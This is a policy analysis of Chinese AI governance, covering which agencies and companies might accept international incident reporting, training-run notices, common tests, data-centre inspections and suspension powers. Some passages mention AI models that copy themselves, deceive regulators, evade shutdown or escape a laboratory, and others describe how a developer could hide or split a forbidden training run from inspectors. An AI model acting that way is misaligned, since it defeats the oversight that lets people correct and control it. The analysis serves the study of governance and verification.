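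Chinese executives have talked publicly about severe risks. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the head of Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model having "its own intentions". Zhipu's chief executive pointed to the company's Seoul pledge. According to Concordia AI, the three discussed risk and safety practice, but none called for binding international rules. The positions of DeepSeek and Alibaba are no clearer, because signing a voluntary pledge does not show whether a company would accept a treaty.

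Given their commercial interests, Chinese companies would probably prefer common tests to limits on training or release, though they might accept more in return for access to chips. Graylin and colleagues found at the 2026 World AI Conference that the Chinese industry's main grievances were export controls and American blacklisting. Companies therefore have reason to favour a bargain in which China accepts some safety duties and Washington relaxes its controls, although none has publicly proposed one.

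### A path to binding rules or a substitute for them?

Singer gives the best evidence that voluntary promises can prepare the way for law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced a joint industry pledge. Singer says this work laid the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the first of which came out at the end of 2021. The December 2024 pledge could still become regulation on a similar schedule, so the lack of a frontier safety rule by late 2026 does not show that the process has failed.

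However, the earlier pledge led to Chinese rules that the CAC could write and enforce as it liked, not to Beijing accepting foreign oversight. Singer also sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an idea before endorsing an international one, as when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration was only a political commitment, so this pattern offers no example of a company pledge leading to a treaty with inspections.

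Voluntary measures also appear to be taking the place of stricter rules on frontier risk. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. She said the system relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report to the government in time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly describes testing as a way for China to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation. A minister who wanted to avoid a new law could cite the pledge, the benchmark and the certificates as proof that industry was already dealing with the problem.

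But the government does not rely on voluntary commitments alone for subjects it considers urgent. On 9 July 2026, 31 internet companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a voluntary pact on how AI agents handle personal information. Six days later, binding rules issued by the CAC and four other agencies on human-like AI services took effect, according to ChinaAET (2026). The mandatory standard on agent safety now being drafted suggests that the government may also be moving from voluntary commitments to law on some frontier risks.

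Foreign law could push companies in the same direction. The European Union's AI Act places binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including Chinese developers that offer such models in Europe. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, under which they write a safety framework with risk tiers, or by other equivalent means. A Chinese company that had already written a framework for European regulators would have less reason to oppose a similar requirement from Beijing.

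## Real divisions or one policy in several voices

In public, the foreign ministry stresses fairness between countries, the economic planners stress growth, the CAC stresses compliance, and a few scientists warn of catastrophe. These groups may want different things and bargain over policy. Or the leadership may have a single policy, with each institution presenting the part that suits its audience. A diplomat speaking to African governments would talk about training and equal rights, and a regulator speaking to Alibaba would talk about filing requirements, even if they agreed on everything.

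If Chinese agencies bargain with one another over policy, foreign negotiators have reason to look for allies among them, for instance by offering to recognise test results from MIIT's institutes in return for the ministry's support for a duty to report incidents. If the leadership has a single policy, such an offer will achieve little unless it changes the leaders' minds, and a sympathetic remark from one ministry may mean nothing.

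### Fragmented authoritarianism

The bargaining explanation draws on the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, which Lieberthal and Oksenberg introduced in *Policy making in China* (1988). According to Mertha's summary in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), the agencies and regions that must enforce a central policy reshape it to suit their own goals, so policy changes in small steps through bargaining.

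China's system of ranks helps explain why. A ministry cannot give orders to another ministry, or to a province, which has the same rank. If a policy needs several of them, each can hold it up. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) describes bargaining as negotiation over resources between units that can in effect veto each other's plans. The reforms of the 1980s encouraged this bargaining. Leaders became less likely to purge or demote officials whose proposals lost, so officials argued harder for their proposals, and many agencies and localities gained money they could spend on their own priorities.

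For AI, the theory would predict slow rule-making, because every agency with a veto has to agree. Mandates would be vague so that rivals could sign the same text. Drafts would weaken as agencies demanded changes on behalf of the industries they look after. Several bodies would claim the same job, because only the top leadership could assign it to one of them.

The theory's own proponents pointed out its limits. It rested mainly on research into economic agencies, and no foreign scholar had regular access to serving officials of ministerial rank or above. When contributors to Lieberthal and Lampton's book examined personnel policy, education and the armed forces, they found much less bargaining. Bargaining was most likely where tangible resources were at stake, both sides needed each other and the rules for reaching a decision were unclear. Above the ministries, power was highly concentrated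 and personal. Even in its original form, the theory suits a dispute between the NDRC and the CAC over data much better than a decision by Xi about the PLA.

Mertha's revision added "policy entrepreneurs", people outside the agencies in charge of a policy, including journalists, activists and officials with only a marginal connection to the subject. They succeed by describing an issue in a way that brings in new allies. For example, opponents of a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan presented the dam as a threat to China's cultural heritage, which gave the culture ministry a legitimate reason to join the dispute.

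Outsiders have also influenced AI policy under Xi. Sheehan found that Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfakes", and the CAC then used it in the title of its 2022 rules. Academics and journalists who documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food-delivery workers helped get worker protections into the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. However, Sheehan also notes that the range of subjects the party treats as politically sensitive has kept growing.

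### Have Xi's commissions ended the bargaining?

Critics of the theory argue that it describes an older China. In *The Party leads on everything* (2019), the German research institute MERICS described top-down decision-making as the core of Xi's system, with party commissions under Xi and his deputies directing the rest of the state.

*Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics*, a chapter in a book on the Chinese state, explains how these groups make agencies cooperate. A leading small group brings department heads together under a more senior official, and the party has since turned several of these groups into commissions. The group's leader can influence whether the department heads are promoted. In one 2009 case, a retired group leader opposed the promotion of an official who had ignored the leader's orders and often missed meetings, which delayed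 the promotion by a year.

A leader's personal prestige matters too. After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, senior generals in the disaster relief group were reportedly reluctant to follow its leader, Premier Wen Jiabao. The chapter argues that Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, lacked the prestige to make agencies work together, whereas Xi has plenty, especially after his anti-corruption campaign. On this view, agencies still have different interests but much less freedom to bargain over them.

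A system that relies on one leader's authority can weaken when that leader leaves or turns to something else. The same chapter reports that a leading group on food safety essentially stopped working after its forceful head, Vice Premier Wu Yi, retired. Jiang (2023), in *Leading Small Groups, Agency Coordination, and Policy Making in China*, studied 26 State Council leading groups from 2004 to 2015 and found that some coordinated policy much better than others. Conflict between agencies could delay a policy, and a leader with enough authority could get it moving again. Most of that period came before Xi created his most important commissions, so the study cannot show how well they work.

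Military-civil fusion, Xi's programme for linking defence and civilian industry, is a closer test because it involves the planners, state companies and the army. Although Xi has chaired a commission for it since 2017, the Japan Forum on International Relations' *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) found no sign that the NDRC, the military and the agency that supervises state-owned companies had agreed on what they wanted. A few state conglomerates dominated the arms industry and had a lot to lose from outside competition. The essay did not conclude that the programme had failed, and it allowed that Beijing might have deliberately left local officials some freedom.

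Asia Society goes further and calls China's AI governance "fragmented by design". In its view, overlapping agencies check one another's power, more so since the 2022 party congress because Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. If so, he has gained more control over the agencies while keeping them apart. This is an outside interpretation, but it explains why a strong leader might tolerate a system that coordinates badly.

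The leadership has shown some concern about overlap between the party's commissions. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed new rules under which commissions were to avoid "taking over others' functions". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations*, the rules could mean either that Xi was tightening his control or that other leaders were limiting it. The article also reproduces an unofficial list of ten commissions, none of them devoted to AI, so a dispute over AI might involve several at once.

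Xi can probably end any dispute between ministries that reaches him. But Sheehan, writing in 2023, saw no sign that Xi had involved himself in the details of AI regulation the way he had with private tutoring and Covid lockdowns. Xi had set general aims, such as the 2018 instruction to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and left officials to interpret them.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

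The 2023 rules on generative AI are the best-documented case of Chinese agencies changing an AI policy. The CAC published a draft on 11 April, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the final measures appeared in July.

The draft set requirements that no developer could reliably meet. It required companies to ensure that their training data, which they collect from millions of websites, was true, accurate, objective and diverse. It also required the text a chatbot produced to be "true and accurate", but all such systems sometimes invent facts. Under a strict reading, a company could break the rules each time its chatbot got a historical date wrong.

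The final text weakened these demands and several others.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | The CAC alone | The CAC, NDRC, education ministry, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security and broadcasting regulator |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the developer does not offer the system to the public |
| Training data | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them |
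| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to regulators; no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | All services for the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
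| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No separate fine; existing laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |

The final measures also added support for industry. They encouraged sharing computing power and building public platforms for training data, and they called for China to take part in writing international rules on generative AI. They did not describe the kind of rules China wanted.

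The list of signatories would have grown somewhat even if nobody had objected to the draft. Sheehan explains that the CAC normally brings in other agencies when it finalises a rule, because their signatures commit them to it and help with enforcement. But only MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security had joined the CAC in signing the deep synthesis rules eight months earlier. The additions in 2023 included the NDRC and MOST, which are responsible for economic growth and research. The help with computing power matches the NDRC's work on data centres, and the research exemption suits MOST and the universities. It is reasonable to infer that these agencies asked for some of the changes, but the final text does not show who proposed them.

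Sheehan described an unusually lively debate over the draft, in which companies lobbied and scholars discussed it in articles and public workshops. Their main worry was that strict content rules would crush a young industry. The CAC reportedly also bargained with other agencies. These accounts fit Mertha's version of the theory, in which outsiders supply arguments that officials use against each other.

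The leadership was changing its emphasis too. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft came out, the Politburo called for developing general-purpose AI, creating an environment that encouraged innovation, and guarding against risks. Someone who believes in a single policy could argue that the CAC adjusted its text to match the new emphasis. Publishing a draft is also a normal way to find out which demands are impractical, so the CAC may have expected to soften the text.

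Although the generative AI rules became much weaker, they took about three months to finish, compared with four for the recommendation algorithm rules and ten for the deep synthesis rules. They should have taken a long time if agencies with vetoes had been fighting over the text without direction from above. This speed fits Jiang's finding that a leader's authority can get a policy moving despite conflict between agencies, though urgency could have had the same effect, since Chinese companies were waiting to release their chatbots.

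The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Agencies and companies disagreed about how heavily the rules should burden developers, and the leadership's concern about falling behind favored the advocates of growth. They had much less room to bargain over political control, and the requirement on socialist values survived. The case is good evidence that Chinese agencies can soften a domestic AI rule, but not that they can overturn a priority the leadership has clearly set.

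### Why a treaty could be different

The bargaining in 2023 was about a rule that Chinese agencies would enforce on Chinese companies. The CAC could publish a draft, collect objections and revise it without asking another government. A treaty's text is usually secret until late in the negotiation, and foreign governments have to agree to any changes. Companies and scholars would find it harder to intervene, and a Chinese agency that disliked a clause might have to object before Chinese diplomats accepted it.

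The leaders would also be more involved. A treaty that allowed foreigners into data centres would affect national security and relations with Washington, and Xi is far less likely to leave those to officials than the wording of a rule on training data. Such a decision may fit what a contributor to Lieberthal and Lampton's book called "competitive persuasion" better than it fits bargaining. The term described how research institutes under Premier Zhao Ziyang competed with ministries in the 1980s to convince him of their proposals. The institutes had no veto and few resources to trade. Their influence depended on his attention, and most lost standing after his removal in 1989. Scholars who want China to accept AI oversight are in a similar position.

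The three conditions that encourage bargaining would apply only in part. Inspection would put valuable resources at stake, including chips and computing centres. But the foreign ministry would need the NDRC and the CAC to make a treaty work, and it would have little to offer them in return because they would have little need of it. The rules for reaching a decision are unclear mainly to outsiders, and Xi and his senior colleagues can settle the question if they choose to.

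Agencies that disagreed in 2023 might agree about international oversight. Judging by their responsibilities, the NDRC, the CAC and the PLA each have reasons to resist inspections. China could therefore have real divisions over domestic AI policy and still be united in opposing verified limits.

Mertha gives a counterexample from trade, where he expected outsiders to have little influence. In 2001 Huang Fajing, a cigarette-lighter manufacturer, learned that the European Union was planning a child-safety standard that threatened exports from his city, Wenzhou. Officials told him lighters were too unimportant for them to act. He paid for a conference, invited journalists and presented the standard as another foreign attempt to hold China back. A new trade bureau in Beijing was looking for its first case and took his. Huang later joined official delegations to Europe, and the EU eventually stopped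 basing its rule on the price of a lighter, which China regarded as a significant victory.

The cigarette lighter case shows that domestic lobbying can affect China's foreign negotiations. But national security was not at stake, and Huang wanted Beijing to resist a foreign rule. A company that wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres could copy his methods, and the appeal to national pride would work at least as well. A scientist would find it harder to use those methods to argue for letting inspectors in.

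Agencies could still weaken a treaty after China had joined it. Research in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume found that middle-ranking officials treated vague policies much as if they had no policy at all. If a treaty required members to report "serious" AI incidents promptly, the CAC might count only incidents that affected the public, and the police might count only crimes. Neither definition would cover an AI agent that had briefly escaped from a laboratory. A treaty that listed the reportable events, named the responsible office and set a deadline would leave less room for such narrow readings.

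### Observations that would show a real division

Differences in tone are weak evidence, since real divisions and a single policy voiced by several agencies would both produce them. Shared language is not much stronger evidence. The AI+ plan repeats the foreign ministry's support for the UN, and the foreign ministry cites the CAC's safety framework. This overlap could reflect a single policy, but agencies also end up with common texts after bargaining over their differences.

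In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) identified three approaches to AI governance. The CAC wrote binding rules, MIIT's research academy developed tests and certificates, and MOST promoted ethics committees. In 2021 the CAC led a three-year plan for governing algorithms, which eight other bodies also signed. Sheehan thought the CAC had probably added the plan's references to trustworthy algorithms and ethics committees at the request of MIIT and MOST. The agencies competed for influence, but their approaches could also complement each other, because the CAC needed technical tests to enforce its demands.

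Better evidence would come from events that a single, well-coordinated policy would make unlikely.

| Observation | Domestic AI policy | International oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Official texts that contradict each other | Large changes between the 2023 draft and final rules, but no open contradiction between ministries | No clear public example |
| A measure that stalls | The AI law announced in 2023 was still unfinished in November 2026 | China ratified the WAICO agreement in less than four months |
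| A rule that becomes weaker | Generative AI rules, 2023 | Hard to judge, because negotiating drafts are secret |
| Several bodies competing for one job | Groups that wanted to become China's AI safety institute | No clear public example |
| A dispute over who leads a delegation | Not applicable | Diplomats led in 2024 and economic officials in 2026, with no firm evidence of a dispute |
| An agency that fails to carry out an agreed policy | Ministries not visibly united on military-civil fusion, which includes AI | Existing promises are too general to test |

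In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the legislature that year, and Sheehan thought one might appear by the end of 2024. Almost three and a half years later, an NDRC official was still promising to speed up work on the law. Ministries may have been unable to agree on who would enforce it, as the bargaining explanation would suggest. But the government may also have chosen to wait, since AI was changing quickly and the CAC could keep issuing narrower rules. A leaked draft that gave the same power to different agencies would be much better evidence of a dispute than the delay alone.

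WAICO's quick ratification is weak evidence of unity, because agencies that agree on a commitment requiring little of them may still disagree on a more demanding one.

There is good evidence so far of real divisions over domestic AI policy, although the disputes concern cost and control more than whether to have rules at all. Divisions over binding international oversight are plausible but undocumented. No ministry has publicly backed inspections that another has rejected. The lack of public disagreement could mean that officials agree, that they are keeping their differences private, or that nobody has had to decide.

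The incident channel with Washington could be a better test, because it would require several agencies to share information they might prefer to keep. If Beijing quickly named one office to run it and told the CAC, the police and the MSS what to report, that would suggest firm direction from the leadership. Competing contact points or months without a definition of an incident would fit the bargaining explanation, but only if Washington was not causing the delay. The most useful evidence would be a Chinese order setting out each agency's duties, followed by a real incident that showed whether the agencies obeyed it.

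## Which international obligations each group could accept

Chinese institutions have responded publicly to summit declarations, a hotline and a founding agreement, but never to a detailed design for an AI inspectorate. This section therefore compares their likely reactions to a hypothetical agency, assuming that China and the United States would both join. No government has proposed this particular agency. It would have five powers: to receive reports of AI incidents, to receive notice of training runs above 10^26 operations, to require common tests before release, to inspect data centres, and to suspend a dangerous project.

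Requirements to report incidents and give notice of training runs are notification duties, and common tests are a binding standard. Inspection and suspension powers would let the agency check and enforce a verified limit.

### Incident reports

Most of the Chinese groups could probably accept a duty to report incidents. The foreign ministry has already endorsed a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The CAC collects urgent reports on cybersecurity. Xue Lan has proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of frontier risks.

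The groups would be more likely to disagree over what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo's suggested trigger, an agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer, would also cover events that hurt nobody. The police and the MSS would probably prefer Chan's threshold, because filing fewer reports would reveal less about how they detect intrusions. Companies would prefer it too, for commercial reasons. Scientists studying loss of control would learn more from Triolo's wider definition, which includes near misses.

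### Notice of large training runs

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it as a reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A training run of that size would take about 96 days on 30,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The Chinese rules on chatbots and ethics review contain no such threshold.

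A notice would not stop a run, so the planners could accept it more easily than a cap. But rivals would learn a good deal about China's chip supply even from a bare notice giving the developer, place, dates and amount of computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported. A notice that named a data centre a Chinese company rented abroad could help American officials cut off the company's access to it. Companies would therefore want a promise that nobody would use the notices to enforce export controls.

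Academic internationalists have come closest to endorsing this power. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the dialogues' Beijing Statement set red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators, and called on governments to register domestic training runs above a threshold. An international agency could then collect those registrations. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have both signed the dialogues' statements on red lines, according to Asia Society.

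The PLA would almost certainly want its own training runs exempted from any obligation to give notice. The foreign ministry and the CAC have not published a view on requiring notice of training runs.

### Common tests before release

Common tests have the broadest appeal. Wang Yi has called for talks on globally applicable standards, MIIT's institutes could do some of the testing, and companies could use the resulting certificates to sell abroad. The CAC would probably accept tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks if Chinese laboratories ran them and the treaty left political content to each country. The security services would have reason to seek an exemption for models built for their own use.

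Even safety assessments raise a dispute about access. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider a meaningful assessment impossible without access to the system being tested. Officials in Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to hand over American technology. The same argument would apply to an unreleased model at Alibaba or ByteDance, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials would welcome it there.

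Asia Society thinks that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most workable subjects for an early agreement, since neither government wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties. Cyber tests would be harder to agree on because both governments conduct cyber operations.

### Inspection of data centres

The planners, the CAC, the security services and the companies would probably all be wary of inspections. The NDRC is building a national computing network and may not want to disclose its full capacity. A cloud company would worry about its customers' data and its own designs, and the PLA would worry about espionage.

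The foreign ministry could accept inspections in principle, provided China had consented to them. China already lets the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear facilities that it has offered for inspection, and as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention it admits inspectors to declared chemical plants. An objection to all foreign inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that record. The ministry could argue more convincingly that data centres serve too many users and purposes to be treated like chemical plants.

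The academic internationalists' position is unknown. Xue wants governance mechanisms that allow verification, and CnAISDA has hosted a discussion of technical verification methods, but neither has publicly called for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

### Suspension of a dangerous project

Chinese regulators and ethics committees can already stop AI work, but an international agency would move that decision out of China. If a majority of its board ordered a Shanghai laboratory to stop while an American competitor continued, the laboratory could lose months of progress. The foreign ministry, the planners and the companies would all have grounds to object.

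CnAISDA's founding text is a surprising exception because it calls for the international community to have the power to stop dangerous models, although it does not specify who would give the order. Zhipu's Seoul pledge left the decision to stop a model to the company itself.

Giving the agency a weaker power might attract more support. It could ask for a 30-day halt and publish its reasons, but the home government would decide. China could then comply without accepting that foreigners may command its companies, although a government determined to continue could refuse.

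The table gives each group's likely response. "Stated" means the group, or a prominent member, has published something close to the position, though usually without accepting a legal duty. "Inferred" means the position follows from the group's responsibilities or interests.

| Group | Incident reports | Notice of runs above 10^26 | Common tests | Data-centre inspection | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
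| Foreign ministry | Supports a channel with Washington (stated) | No known position (unknown) | Supports talks on common standards (stated) | Possible with China's consent (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) |
| NDRC, MIIT and MOST | Acceptable if narrow (inferred) | Reluctant, but less so than over a cap (inferred) | Acceptable, especially to MIIT (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) |
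| CAC | Acceptable if it controls the reports (inferred) | No known position (unknown) | Acceptable if Chinese laboratories test (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) | Would keep the power at home (inferred) |
| PLA and security services | Acceptable for serious civilian incidents (inferred) | Would exempt military runs (inferred) | Would exempt their own models (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) | Opposed for military projects (inferred) |
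| Academic internationalists | Support notification (stated) | Some support registration at home (stated) | Support mutual recognition (stated) | No known position (unknown) | CnAISDA supports the aim (stated) |
| Companies | Prefer a high threshold and confidentiality (inferred) | Fear use in export controls (inferred) | Support if certificates open markets (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) | Opposed (inferred) |

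### What Chinese law allows

Three Chinese laws would affect whether a data centre operator in Guizhou could give a visiting inspector three months of records showing who used its chips.

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval. Violators face fines of up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious, and could lose their business licences. It is debatable whether an international agency that China had joined would count as such a body. If it did not, Article 31, which governs the export of "important data", could still apply, with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan.

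The law firm Han Kun reads Article 36 as requiring approval when no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocal arrangement applies. The wording can also be read more strictly, so that a treaty guides how officials handle a request but the company must still wait for their approval. A treaty could remove the doubt if Beijing approved whole categories of records in advance.

State secrets are harder to define in advance. Under Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), they can include information about science and technology, the economy or defence if its disclosure could harm national security or interests. Under Article 15, the national secrecy administration sets their scope, alone or with other central bodies, while the Central Military Commission sets the scope of military secrets. According to Morrison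 Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to such secrets. A private start-up may therefore hold none, at least until it takes on sensitive government work.

The full Chinese text appears in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), and several of its provisions would matter to an inspector:

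- Article 28 prohibits mailing or shipping secret material abroad. People may carry or transmit it out of the country only with official approval.
- Article 36 requires organisations to protect data that becomes a state secret once someone combines it. A national total of computing power could qualify even if the figure for each data centre did not.
- Article 37 tells organisations that give secrets to foreign bodies to follow "relevant state provisions". The 2010 version had required approval from a central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient.
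- Article 40 requires approval before anyone opens a military zone or another secret site to outsiders.

Article 13 of the law could help an agency because it also covers secrets that China has promised a foreign party to keep. An American incident report could therefore receive legal protection in Beijing, though this would not stop the Ministry of State Security from seeing it.

The Counter-Espionage Law puts inspectors and the people who talk to them at personal risk. Article 4, as revised in 2023, defines espionage to include acts by foreign organisations or individuals to steal, pry into, buy or illegally provide state secrets, intelligence, and other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests. An engineer who answered an unexpected question about chip supplies might fear prosecution even if the answer was not a state secret. A treaty would need to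 give inspectors immunity for their official work, and Beijing would need to protect Chinese staff who cooperated with them.

The state can authorise access. The data and secrecy laws provide for official approval, and the espionage law's reference to "illegally" providing information leaves room for lawful disclosure. The legislature could also amend all three. But under Article 31 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law, carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. Officials could cite it to turn away an inspector even after China had ratified the treaty. The agency would therefore need a procedure for disputed visits, with a short deadline and an agreed consequence for refusal.

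### What evidence could settle the main disputes

Whether severe risk outweighs lost development is partly a factual question. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Beijing was giving development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. Evidence that Chinese frontier models repeatedly evaded shutdown under realistic conditions would strengthen the case for limits, as would a model's serious escape from a Chinese laboratory. To gauge the lost development, the NDRC could estimate how much of the growth it expects from AI depends on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the share is small, a limit would reduce growth less than the planners might fear. Even with good figures, ministers would still have to decide how much growth to give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

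Whether an agreement covers military systems depends more on political choices than on research. Article 54 of the Data Security Law leaves military data rules to the Central Military Commission, so a civilian ministry could not open PLA records by itself. In September, China and the United States agreed to create the AI channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They may prefer to keep AI and military issues separate. A military exemption would make talks easier but would let either government move a forbidden training run to a military site. The best evidence of China's position would be a draft treaty clause on military systems or an order from the commission on how the PLA must comply.

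A visitor to a data centre may learn about its chips and security, but someone with access to a model's parameters could copy the model itself. Liu Chong's proposal would not require countries to share parameters, but its published summary does not mention site visits. The dispute over parameters concerns only models whose parameters are not public.

A trial inspection could help show whether inspections would expose secrets and whether they would catch violations. Chinese security officers could try to reconstruct secrets from everything the inspectors recorded at an ordinary commercial data centre. In a second exercise, the operator could hide a forbidden training run and see whether inspectors found it. If the inspectors both learned too much and missed too much, the design would need to change before any government relied on it.

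Equal treatment is an issue for Washington as much as for Beijing. Asia Society describes an American executive order of June 2026 under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The Commerce Department has also used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, so an agency with Chinese staff would need exceptions to American law too.

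The latest chip restrictions have made equality harder to negotiate. China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout of the Shenzhen summit, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Beijing would have good evidence of equal treatment if the United States bound its own developers to the same duties and admitted inspectors on the same terms.

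Chinese diplomats would also have to explain what equality would mean for other countries. Under the nuclear system, China and the four other recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, while most other countries must declare all their nuclear material. If the United States and China claimed similar privileges over AI, countries such as Brazil or Indonesia could fairly object that the rules were not universal.

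### Designs that reveal less

Governments could exchange test methods without sharing models. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. Each country would run an agreed test on its own models and send the other the result.

A partial precedent exists inside the United States. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Together they developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests. Asia Society reports that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, is sharing the method with other developers, who can use it without Anthropic's model or the government's secrets. The precedent is only partial because these developers have no reason to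 suspect each other of hiding a weapons programme.

China and the United States could first try the agreed test on the same open-weight model. If a laboratory in Shanghai and one in Washington got similar scores, each government would have some evidence that the other's testers were competent. Neither government would know whether the other's testers would report honestly on a secret model. The test method may also be sensitive. The June executive order provides for a classified cyber benchmark, because revealing the threshold could expose information about American cyber operations.

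If a government wanted to verify the other side's compliance, inspectors could work under restrictions like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove confidential papers and log off computers. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. At a data centre, the operator could hide the network layout and let inspectors count chips in randomly chosen rooms. The PLA might accept this at a commercial site. But logging off computers would be a bigger obstacle there than at a chemical plant, which has tanks and residues to inspect, because the evidence of a forbidden training run may exist only on those computers.

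It would be hard to tell training from other work using sealed meters that record only computing power. A busy data centre might perform more than 10^26 operations in a few months by answering customers' questions, so the meters would need to collect more information about what the computers do. A developer could also split a training run among several sites. The agency would notice only if it combined the sites' records, and China's secrecy law may protect that kind of combined total.

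Alternatively, the developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of its model before testing. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file, and it does not reveal the parameters. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that the company released the same model it had tested, but not to find out whether the company had a more dangerous model it never declared.

The agency could also audit governments instead of laboratories, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does when it checks how well national authorities supervise aviation. Auditors would ask the CAC how it chose its tests, whether it had punished companies that failed, and how it investigated incidents. This would suit the CAC better than foreign visits to Alibaba, and it would fit the foreign ministry's emphasis on sovereignty. But a laboratory can hide a near miss from other countries much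 more easily than an airline can hide a crash. If the CAC kept a dangerous result out of its files, the auditors would probably never find out.

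## Who decides whether China joins an agency

Even an agency that only audited governments would need a treaty. Chinese law specifies which state bodies draft, approve and ratify treaties, so it is fairly clear whose formal consent an agency would need. The outcome of the internal debate is much harder to predict, because the party's leaders would make the main decisions in private.

### From first draft to ratification

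Suppose several governments opened talks on an agency to receive incident reports and inspect data centres. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the foreign ministry, alone or jointly with another department, would recommend that China take part and would draft a Chinese position. The State Council would then decide whether to proceed. Its power to conclude treaties comes from Article 89 of the constitution, as the Organization for the Study of Treaty Law explains.

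In October 2022 the State Council approved more detailed measures on how its departments take part in concluding treaties. They took effect in January 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties*. The measures put the foreign ministry in charge of overseeing treaties and guiding other departments through negotiations. That role is guidance, so the ministry could not make the CAC accept a clause.

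A Chinese ministry normally circulates a proposal to the affected departments before submitting it for approval. For an inspection treaty, these would include the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the police and the MSS. The State Council could overrule any of them, but officials would be reluctant to send it a draft that the MSS still opposed. The Central Military Commission would have to give the PLA's consent separately.

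Once the State Council had approved the text, an authorised representative would sign it. An inspection treaty would also need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress before it bound China. The 2022 measures list ten types of treaty that need this ratification, and the 1990 law requires it for treaties that conflict with existing Chinese laws. Free access to data-centre records would probably conflict with the data and secrecy laws. The State Council would therefore submit the treaty to the Standing Committee, and if the committee approved it, Xi would ratify it as state president. To join an existing agency, China would skip the signing but still need the committee's approval.

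| Stage | Formal decision | Where the party comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Opening talks | State Council, on the foreign ministry's recommendation | Leaders set China's aims (inferred) |
| Review by ministries | The sponsoring ministry collects their views | Commissions or senior leaders settle disputes (inferred) |
| Approval and signature | State Council approves; an authorised representative signs | A report to the Central Committee if vital national interests are involved (published rule) |
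| Ratification | Standing Committee votes; the president ratifies | Party leadership of the committee's work (published for legislation, inferred for treaties) |
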